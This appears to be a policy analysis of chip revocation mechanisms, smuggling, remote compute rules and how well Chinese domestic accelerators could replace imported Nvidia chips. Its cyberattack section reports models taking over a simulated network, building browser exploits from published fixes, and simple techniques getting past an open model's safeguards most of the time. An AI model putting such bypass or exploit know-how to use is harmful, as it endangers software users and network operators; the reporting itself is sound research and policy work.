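I is the imported stock, legal and smuggled, and D is the domestic stock, both in H100e. g is the fraction of imported computing power that comes from governed chips whose mechanism still works. If half of that computing power came from governed chips and the state's engineers had defeated the mechanism on a fifth of those, g would be 0.4.

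On ChinaTalk's figures, I is 912,000 and D is 904,000. If g were 25 percent, China would lose about 13 percent of its onshore stock (0.25 × 912,000 ÷ 1,816,000). The table repeats the calculation with Epoch's smuggling estimates in place of ChinaTalk's.

| g | ChinaTalk (452,000 smuggled) | Epoch median (660,000) | Top of Epoch's range (1.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 13% | 14% | 17% |
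| 100% | 50% | 55% | 70% |

Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch's median barely changes the share of China's computing power that revocation could reach, but changing g can move that share from zero to more than half. Even if every imported chip stopped, China would keep the 904,000 H100e it had made itself. The loss of useful work could be smaller than these percentages if some of the stopped chips had been idle, or larger if domestic chips fell short of their rated speed.

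### Why g is close to zero today

The chips already in China have no known revocation mechanism, so g starts at or near zero. Petrie's licensing scheme could in principle reach some of them through a firmware update, but the owner would have to install it. A Chinese data centre that suspected what the update contained would keep the old version. The protections against tampering that Petrie relies on would not prevent this, since they do not force anyone to update.

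Nvidia could try to make the update hard to refuse, for example by requiring it for new software or repairs. That might persuade a company that depended on Nvidia's help. It would have less effect on the owners of smuggled chips because Nvidia would not service their clusters anyway, as ChinaTalk notes. A government expecting a revocation could also order its data centres to stop updating and put up with older software.

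The Chip Security Act would not change this for chips already delivered. The clause quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, starting no later than a year after the act becomes law. It would not cover an accelerator that is already running in Inner Mongolia and stays there.

### Chips sold in future

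If instead every new accelerator needed a regularly renewed licence to run, wherever Nvidia sold it, smuggling would become much harder to profit from. A smuggler now has to deceive the supplier only once, at the time of sale, whereas somebody would then have to keep obtaining valid licences for each chip for as long as it ran.

Refusing to sell to a customer does not stop others from supplying it. Nvidia says that it put Megaspeed on its block list in June 2025, but Bloomberg later found that the company had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A regulator that could refuse licences would not need to control every seller, because each licence belongs to one chip, whoever owns it. It also would not need to find the 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed's sites, because it could renew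 licences only for the chips that inspectors had seen and let the other licences expire.

Licensing alone would not expose smuggled chips, though, because a front company in Malaysia could keep requesting licences for chips it had sent to China and forward the files. The regulator would also need to check where the chips were. It could use inspections, but these can fail. Epoch AI counts 2,400 chips from one order as smuggled, even though the order was so large that it triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia's staff. Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, which would give an owner time to move chips around before the inspectors came.

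Signal timing would be harder to fool, and Nvidia may be more ready to provide it than the industry has suggested. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could implement the act's tracking measures, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a Newsroom America article citing MIT Technology Review. Nvidia has not confirmed this. If the regulator issued each licence only after a successful location check, a chip in the wrong country would stop working when its current licence ran out.

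Even then, g would rise slowly, because new chips would join a large ungoverned stock. Suppose China imported 312,000 H100e of governed chips a year, matching ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025, and its own factories added 450,000 H100e a year. After one year, g would be 25 percent and a revocation would reach 12 percent of the onshore stock. After three years, g would be just over 50 percent, but a revocation would reach only 23 percent of the onshore stock, because the stock of Chinese-made chips would have grown too. Buyers would probably rush to get ungoverned chips before the requirement took effect, which would slow the rise in g further.

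Restricting sales works against revocation in the same way. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to put in the annual defence bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal reports. The ban might limit China's computing power now, but it would also leave Washington with fewer chips there to revoke later. According to Epoch's count of chip owners, Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power by the end of 2025, measured by rated speed and excluding smuggled chips.

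### Cutting off remote compute

Remote compute makes up about 36 percent of ChinaTalk's count. The United States could cut it off by law, separately from revocation. On ChinaTalk's central figures, this would remove 1.03 million H100e, compared with 912,000 if every imported chip in China stopped working. Doing both would remove about 68 percent of the total. Because g is near zero, only cutting off remote compute could have much effect now.

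The remote figure is the least certain in the inventory. Zakaria built it from a list of known projects and gave each a range. The largest uncertainty concerns a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the American cloud company Oracle. He added projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, made allowances for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and multiplied the result to cover undiscovered deals. He also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, but none would tell him. If the onshore estimate is right, his range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e means a complete cut-off could remove between a quarter and half of the computing power available to China.

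The Megaspeed records give some idea of the size of individual deals. Stanciuc reports that they link Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, to refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for Nvidia systems, under a supply agreement that runs to March 2028. If chips rented under such an agreement had secretly gone to China, they would belong in the smuggled row instead, and counting them in both rows would overstate China's total.

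Latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances, does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using this remote capacity for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suggests that it probably does. The chips in a training run have to exchange results quickly with each other, which they can do inside one Malaysian data centre, and their distance from the engineers in China hardly matters. A reader of the article also objected to the latency claim, and thought that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The overseas clusters often contain newer chips than China can buy legally, so losing them could damage training more than everyday services.

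Washington has already begun to restrict this access. The rule that alarmed Tencent in November took effect on the 19th. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

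Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot escape the rule by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. Chinese companies would have to spread the 1.03 million H100e (ChinaTalk's figure) over about 1,350 unconnected sites to keep all of it below the threshold.

The rule has less force over data centres that already have their chips. Those serving Chinese companies before it took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The stated penalty for carrying on without one is that they may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but mild for those that already have all they need. Morrison Foerster considers Commerce's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

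The Remote Access Security Act would give the government a firmer legal basis by letting it control remote access itself under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export-control law was written for goods that move from one place to another, and the November rule still works through the supply of chips. The bill, which is not yet law, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

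A week before the November rule took effect, Chinese companies were hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity overseas, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). Unlike a stockpile of chips at home, rented capacity does not protect a state from a later ban on sales. A state worried about both revocation and remote cut-offs would do better to spend the same money on ungoverned chips inside its own borders, even if they were slower.

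## What already-trained models can do on the chips that remain

If every imported accelerator in China stopped working, Chinese companies would still have their trained models, because the weights are stored on ordinary drives, which need no licence. Domestic chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s would remain to run them.

### The smallest system that can run a large model

To run a model, a state needs at least enough chips to hold the model's weights in memory. LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, as Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (2026), so seven of them can hold the whole model at 4 bits per weight, and thirteen can hold it at 8 bits.

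Arithmetic is less of a problem. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it divides most of its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. All the weights must be in memory, but on average only 48 billion are used per token. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 9.6 × 10¹³ operations, fewer than Llama 3 70B needs, although LongCat has 23 times as many weights.

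Seven chips would not serve many people, because each open conversation also takes up memory. For Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with one trillion weights, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts this at about 280 megabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. If LongCat is similar, the 96 gigabytes left over on seven chips would hold about 340 such conversations, or only about 21 conversations of 128,000 tokens, a length that AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) can reach in long programming jobs. An eighth chip would more than double both numbers.

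Sharing one copy of a model among many users saves a lot of time. Epoch modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6. To write 1,000 tokens for each user, the rack spends about 0.87 seconds reading the weights, whether it serves one user or hundreds. Each user adds only half a millisecond of reading, so 870 users wait about 1.3 seconds, roughly 50% longer than a single user would. Beyond 870 users, the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and adding users slows everyone down. Real racks are slower. When Epoch fitted its calculations to actual tests, the rack's expected output fell from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

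A state short of chips would therefore do best with a few large, busy systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 Ascend chips into one machine, which Cunningham considers about the right size for serving DeepSeek's V4 model. Huawei's roughly 650,000 Ascend 910C chips could hold 93,000 copies of LongCat at seven chips each, or fill about 1,700 CloudMatrix machines, each serving far more people than one copy of LongCat. Secrecy limits this kind of sharing, because an intelligence agency that keeps its documents on an isolated network needs its own copy of a model there, even if only fifty analysts use it.

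Losing chips reduces how many copies of a model a state can run and how many people can use them. Only an almost total loss would stop the state from running a large model at all.

### Could domestic chips carry China's existing use?

In a demand-side analysis for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated that all Chinese inference in early 2026 needed 237,000 H100e running continuously. Inference chips are idle some of the time, because demand drops at night and operators keep some capacity free for surges. He assumed they work 55 percent of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000 H100e.

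For training, Corvino started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and added 50 percent for likely under-reporting. He then scaled this up to cover other laboratories, failed experiments and other kinds of models, reaching 298 million H100e-hours a year. That would take 128,000 H100e running at 80 percent utilization for four months a year. He estimated that China needed about 558,000 H100e altogether.

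On paper, then, China could have lost all its imported and rented chips and still done everything it was doing, if its domestic chips delivered at least 62 percent of their rated speed. The table shows how the surplus changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

| Assumption | Need (H100e) | Compared with 904,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Corvino's central estimate | 558,000 | 346,000 to spare |
| Inference chips busy 70% of the time | 467,000 | 437,000 to spare |
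| Inference chips busy 40% of the time | 721,000 | 183,000 to spare |
| Inference doubles | 990,000 | 86,000 short |
| Inference grows fivefold | 2.28 million | 1.38 million short |

The surplus remains at every utilization rate Corvino considers for inference. To estimate how many chips China owned, he used a second rate, dividing 558,000 by 20 percent, his guess at the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment, to get 2.8 million. But the 558,000 already includes idle inference chips, so he seems to have counted their idle time twice. On his figures, about 237,000 H100e are working on inference and an average of 34,000 on training. Dividing their sum by 20 percent would give a total of only 1.4 million. This weakens the apparent agreement between his total and ChinaTalk's count of chips, but it doesn't affect his estimate of what China needs.

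Whether idle chips would help after a revocation depends on why they are idle. A chip kept in reserve could start work within hours, but one still in a crate or in a building without power could not.

A ChinaTalk reader objected that China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, by an official Chinese figure, which would take 7.3 million H100e. That follows from Corvino's assumption that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, but evidence from DeepSeek suggests a much faster rate. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to some 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells, or roughly 10,000 H100e. Cunningham estimates that these could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's larger model, V4 Pro. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens would take 290,000 to 450,000 H100e, which is consistent with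 Corvino's 431,000. The two rates probably differ largely because Cunningham's totals include the prompts and documents a model reads, and a model reads much faster than it writes.

The surplus looks less comfortable when measured in memory. Huawei's 910Bs (64 gigabytes each) and 910Cs have about 122,000 terabytes in total, while China's 1.5 million H20s have about 144,000. If the H20s stopped working, China would lose only 224,000 H100e of compute, but more memory than all of Huawei's chips have. Companies that serve their models on H20s would be badly affected.

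Growth in use is the biggest threat to the surplus. Corvino estimates that worldwide token use is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, Chinese inference would have used up the surplus in less than five months by reaching 1.8 times its early-2026 level. China has made more chips since then, and its need for computing power may have grown more slowly than token use because more efficient models need less computing power per token. Even so, Epoch estimates that worldwide demand for tokens from a model of fixed size and price is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold.

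China's surplus of computing capacity has probably gone. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes capacity sitting idle in 2024, after many companies had given up training their own large models. It reports that the glut was expected to end in mid-2025. More recently, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, came close to its server limit after launching Kimi K3 and paused new subscriptions, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. One company's shortage doesn't prove a national one, since others may have had chips to spare. But after a revocation, somebody would have to move any spare capacity to where it was needed.

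### What a government would keep running

A government that could not meet all demand would have to ration, and would probably protect military, intelligence, police and cyber operations first. Corvino's breakdown of inference gives a rough idea of what that would leave for everyone else.

| Use | H100e running | Share of inference | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, military-related and industrial systems | 45,000 | 19% | Protect most of it |
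| Businesses using models through their own software | 50,000 | 21% | Protect essential services, cut the rest |
| Recommendations on shopping and video apps | 30,000 | 13% | Simplify |
| Casual users, about 300 million people | 1,000 | under 1% | Keep |
| Everything else, including regular chatbot users and video generation | 111,000 | 47% | Cut, starting with video |

Cutting off 300 million casual users, who ask a few short questions a day, would save less than half a percent of inference compute, so a government worried about public anger would have little reason to do it. Serving them, everything in the first row and half of business use would take 71,000 H100e running, or about 129,000 installed at Corvino's 55 percent, which is a seventh of the domestic stock.

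Before cutting off any users, the government could move them to smaller models. Cunningham calculates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascend chips could in theory process 24 trillion tokens a day with the smaller V4 Flash, compared with 6.9 trillion with V4 Pro. DeepSeek already has some of that gain, because Flash handles an estimated 70 percent of its agent traffic. Operators could also run non-urgent work at night. Epoch reports that Anthropic, which is also short of chips, has cut quotas at busy hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times.

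Pausing all training would free another 128,000 H100e. This would be the easiest cut to make in the first week because no user would notice, but it would do the most damage if it continued for years.

### How much computing power armies and police use

Corvino is least confident in the first row of the table, which gives 45,000 H100e to surveillance, the army and industry combined. China has 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras, so even if surveillance used all 45,000, there would be only about one H100e for every 14,000 cameras. Small chips in or near the cameras can detect a face or a car, but following the same person from one camera to the next may require data-centre chips. If that took one H100e per 1,000 cameras, surveillance alone would need about 650,000 running continuously, nearly three times Corvino's estimate for all Chinese inference. The true figure could be anywhere between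 45,000 and 650,000, and a state that relies on this kind of surveillance might find it hard to maintain with the chips that remain.

More evidence exists on the military, but it consists of individual purchases. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick drew on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military had published over three years. The requests for computing power they describe are small:

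- One laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures, using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.
- Another request was for a single server with H20s, to run simulations.
- A third unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, which is about what 1,140 processor cores can do in a year.

The researchers found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. A thousand requests for sixteen H100s each would total 16,000 H100e, under 2 percent of China's domestic stock. But McFaul and Bresnick warn that the documents don't show the scale of military use, and the military would not advertise for suppliers to secret programmes. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) says that large new AI data centres are serving military applications, which suggests much heavier use.

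The documents are more informative about what the military wants. One unit requested a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing and analysing flight paths. Others wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, practise cyberattacks and produce propaganda. A few servers could easily handle the translation and document work. Many of the documents also require domestic technology, so revocation might affect the military less than civilian companies.

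McFaul and Bresnick still conclude that restricting chips would hold back the Chinese military, because it relies on civilian laboratories for its models. This is a good argument about future models, but the DeepSeek models already installed on a military base would keep working as well as before.

### Attacks that need few chips

Cyberattacks are the best test of the claim that dangerous uses take little computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

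If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $168 buys 84 chip-hours, or about half a day on an eight-chip server. A thousand H100s could then make nearly 300 such attempts a day. This conversion is rough, because OpenAI's prices include its profit and the model runs on newer chips, but it suggests that a shortage of chips would not stop a state from attacking.

A real attack would be harder in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also disabled the model's safeguards. A state with its own copy of the weights could do the same, but no state outside the United States is likely to have a copy, since OpenAI has not published the weights.

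The best guide to what other states could keep is the open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The strongest of these for hacking is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares it with the closed models of six or seven months earlier. Other estimates are similar:

- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
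- The American government's testing centre judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as a Claude model from February, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. In overall ability it matched a GPT model from the previous December.

Kimi K3, another leading open model, is further behind. British and American government testers gave it an overall cyber score of 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, as Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

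GLM-5.3 probably could not take over Zero Energy. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed at every attempt, and the two models are about equally good at hacking. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but worse at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so a lag of six or seven months would put an open model of similar ability in March or April 2027. But the laboratories most likely to train it are Chinese, so a revocation before then could delay it.

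The delay might be short, because better hacking doesn't always require a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Much of post-training consists of having the model attempt problems and scoring its answers, which is mostly inference.

GLM-5.3 can already turn published security fixes into serious attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave it fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built web pages that could steal files from visitors. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. The preparation cost over $100,000, and a similar effort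 against Chrome failed. At $2 an hour per H100, $100,000 pays for only about 70 H100s for a month.

The experiment also shows that an old model can remain useful as companies repair the flaws covered in its training data, because it can work from the fixes they publish. Defenders can still make this harder. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired.

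Developers can limit the capabilities of the models they release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights. Moonshot published them in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A state that relied on foreign open models would have only the weakened version, whereas the Chinese government could ask Moonshot for the original, if the company had kept it. Z.ai did much less to limit GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards at all, even when using Z.ai's own service.

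### Work that needs many chips

Open models can also do a lot of ordinary work. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming and agent tasks that have brought Anthropic most of its revenue. The number of chips matters much more for this work, because an economy benefits from millions of people using a model at once.

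Epoch reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 2 trillion a day. At Cunningham's rates for V4 Pro, that would take about 7,000 to 10,000 Ascend chips. Ten million workers using AI as heavily would need roughly 780,000 to 1.2 million chips, and by ChinaTalk's count Huawei had made only about 1.25 million 910Bs and 910Cs. After losing its imported chips, China could run a good model for every ministry, but not for every office worker who might use it this much.

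Long tasks make the shortage worse because, as a conversation grows, the model has to read more of the earlier text to generate each new token. Epoch estimates that all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000, and agents' requests are often closer to the longer length.

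Some new uses consist almost entirely of such work. The newsletter Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens trying out GPT-6 Astra, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes agents that direct other agents, train models and stay on track for billions of tokens. If each agent used 100 million tokens a day, a thousand of them would need 330 to 520 Ascend chips by Cunningham's figures, which almost any state with a domestic chip industry could spare. A million agents would need 330,000 to 520,000 chips, a quarter to two fifths of Huawei's total.

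A state that lost its imported chips could carry out a cyberattack much more easily than it could run large-scale automated AI research, partly because research agents would have to share the remaining chips with the experiments they design.

Losing chips may hurt a state's ability to defend against cyberattacks more than its ability to carry them out, because a defender has to check all the software the country depends on, while an attacker needs only one way into a network. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic's partners used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A state with few chips could still look for flaws in the software that runs its power grid and banks, but it would have to leave much of its other software unchecked while rivals with more chips searched that software for ways in.

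## How well domestic accelerators replace imported ones

On paper, China's own chips could have handled all the work its companies were doing in early 2026 if they delivered at least 62 percent of their rated speed. Whether they can depends on the workload and on which imported chip they replace. Huawei's newest Ascend is at least as good as the H20, which accounts for most of the chips China bought legally. But replacing one smuggled Blackwell takes several Ascends, and more for training than for inference.

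### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Inference has two stages that place different demands on a chip. In prefill, the chip processes the user's input, such as a question and attached documents. All those tokens are available at once, so the chip can read each weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens, and its speed depends on how fast it can do arithmetic. In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time and has to read the weights again for each token, so the speed of reading from memory becomes the limit.

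Huawei makes its main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, in two versions suited to different stages of AI work. According to Epoch AI, both perform 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, about half as many as an H100. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that reads 4 terabytes per second. The 950PR has cheaper memory that reads only 1.6 terabytes per second, probably because Huawei could not get enough HBM.

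The table shows how long each chip would take to read an 8,000-token prompt and write a 1,000-token answer. The times assume the same 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight, a single user, and every chip running at its rated speed.

| Chip | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.6 s | 20.9 s | 21.5 s |
| H20 | 3.8 s | 17.5 s | 21.3 s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.1 s | 17.5 s | 18.6 s |
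| Ascend 950PR | 1.1 s | 43.8 s | 44.9 s |

The 950DT finishes first, ahead of an H100, even though the H100 has twice its arithmetic speed. The 950PR takes more than twice as long as the 950DT, entirely because of its memory.

Single-user tests understate the disadvantage of chips with slow arithmetic. Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves hundreds of people at once, or when it runs agents that read long documents and write short replies.

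Operators can run prefill and decode on different chips. A Chinese company might use 950PRs for prefill and H20s for decode, since each chip suits that stage. If the company then lost access to its H20s, its remaining chips would process prompts quickly but generate answers slowly.

### Why training takes the most Ascends

Cunningham, writing for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, modelled how many Ascend chips it takes to match one GB300, one of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips.

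| What the chips have to match | Ascends per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | about 2 |
| Raw arithmetic | about 5 |
| Inference in practice | 3 to 5 |
| Large training runs in practice | 8 to 10 |

Measurements give some support to the inference ratio. In one test, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's Ascends could each process 190 to 300 million tokens a day, which gives a ratio of roughly four to six. However, the test favoured Nvidia because it used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia's chips.

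The training ratio is higher partly because training depends more on arithmetic than inference does, and partly because it requires thousands of chips to work in sync. One slow or broken machine holds up all the others, whereas a fault in one group of inference chips affects only the users that group was serving.

A state that replaced each GB300 with ten Ascends would have ten times as many chips that could fail. If each chip, with its share of cables and other equipment, failed once in ten years, a cluster of 5,000 chips would have a failure about every 18 hours, and a cluster of 50,000 would have one about every hour and three quarters. After a failure, engineers may have to restart the training run from its last saved copy and repeat the work done since then.

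Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend run makes progress for only 40 to 75 percent of the elapsed time, and that its chips run at 30 percent of their rated speed during that time. Huawei reported the 30 percent figure for Pangu Ultra, a model it trained on about 6,000 Ascends.

Nvidia's chips also run well below their rated speeds. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on a model trained on H100s, reports a speed of about 60 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak. But that run used only 192 chips and 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 16-bit. When the texts were 256,000 tokens long, the same chips reached about 20 percent.

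Slow links between chips may matter less than ChinaTalk's comparison of Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis suggests. A mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens between chips that hold different groups of weights, but a chip can do arithmetic while the data travels. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models, DeepSeek calculates that this traffic doesn't slow a chip down if its links carry at least one gigabyte per second for every 6.1 trillion operations per second the chip performs. By that rule, a 950DT needs links of about 160 gigabytes per second, and a GB300, which does arithmetic about five times as fast, needs about 800.

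Epoch AI lists an interconnect bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes per second for each chip in Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which joins up to 8,192 chips. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip has 900 gigabytes per second within its rack of 72 but only 100 outside it. These figures are not quite comparable, because any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, whereas data crossing a SuperPoD passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how congested they get. DeepSeek's rule also leaves out other training traffic, such as the exchange of weight updates.

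### What China would have to replace

Few of China's imported chips are as good as the GB300, so it is a poor guide to China's losses. The next table shows how many 950DTs would match one chip of each kind China has. The GB300's lead over the 950DT grows from five times in raw arithmetic to between eight and ten times in a real training run. For training, the table assumes that every Nvidia chip's lead grows by the same proportion.

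| Imported chip | Arithmetic | Memory speed | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| H100 | 2 | 0.8 | 3 to 4 |
| H200 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 to 4 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 5 | 2 | 8 to 10 |

One Huawei Ascend 950DT can therefore replace an H20 in any workload, and nearly two H20s in training. But China has about 1.5 million H20s. Some 440,000 950DTs would match their combined arithmetic speed, though matching their combined memory speed would take 1.5 million 950DTs or 1.9 million of the older Ascend 910C. That is about three times as many 910Cs as Huawei had made, by ChinaTalk's count. Epoch expects most of the Ascend 950s Huawei makes in 2026 to be 950PRs, and replacing one H20 in decode takes two and a half of those.

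Smuggled chips would be much harder to replace in training. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that 452,000 H100e have been smuggled, and matching them in large training runs would take 1.4 to 1.8 million 950DTs. However, China uses only a fraction of those chips for training. Corvino estimated that all Chinese training needed 128,000 H100e for four months a year. If all of that training had run on Nvidia chips, about 410,000 to 510,000 950DTs could have replaced them.

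In early 2026, China's domestic chips exceeded Corvino's estimate of its needs by 346,000 H100e on paper. Allowing for their lower efficiency in training cuts that surplus to between about 217,000 and 268,000. This calculation assumes that domestic chips run inference at their rated speed, which is reasonable because Cunningham's ratio for inference is no worse than his ratio for raw arithmetic. Growth in use since early 2026 has probably reduced the surplus more than inefficient training has.

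Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would make Hopper-generation imports easier to replace. Huawei has moved its launch up to early 2027, according to *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026). Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, so one 960DT should roughly match an H100 in arithmetic performance. Epoch does not expect an Ascend to come close to a B200 until late 2028.

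### Large models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese chips no longer struggle to train models of moderate quality, but doubts remain about their efficiency and about training the very best models. In June 2026 the prevailing view was that they worked for inference but struggled with training, as Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*.

The biggest change in the evidence came from Meituan's LongCat 2.0. According to *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan's official description of the model, the company trained it entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", which are large linked groups of specialised AI chips. Training covered more than 35 trillion tokens, and the engineers never had to return to an earlier version of the model. The description does not name the chipmaker. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter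 LLM* gives Meituan's figure of more than 50,000 domestic accelerators.

Cunningham estimated most of the details Meituan left out. Training 48 billion active weights on 35 trillion tokens, at six operations per weight per token, takes about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan had said that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. This rules out the Ascend 910C and suggests the 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip from another Chinese company. At 30 percent of rated speed, and allowing for lost time, the run would have taken 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips.

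The true figure could be quite different, because Meituan says only that training took "millions of accelerator-days". On 50,000 chips, two million accelerator-days would take 40 days and five million would take 100. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took, how fast the chips worked or how often they failed, so LongCat shows that Chinese chips can complete a run of this size but not how efficiently they do it.

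LongCat is also not among the best models. Meituan measured its score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, at 59.5, while Anthropic had reported 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham notes that independent tests put LongCat near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

China Telecom has published much more about how it used its chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how the company's Xingchen AGI Lab trained a model with 285 billion weights, 17 billion of them active for each token, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The company has released the weights as Xing4.1-Preview. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) that the model came third in programming and joint third in agent tasks on SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of tests. Its agent score was 0.4 points below the leader's, so the test may be too easy to separate the best models.

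China Telecom's experiments show how problems get worse as a cluster grows. Background work on the machines' CPUs sometimes delayed the programs that assigned tasks to the accelerators. Separating the background work from those programs raised training speed by 1 to 2 percent on 512 accelerators and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192. The company is now training models with a trillion weights on Ascend accelerators.

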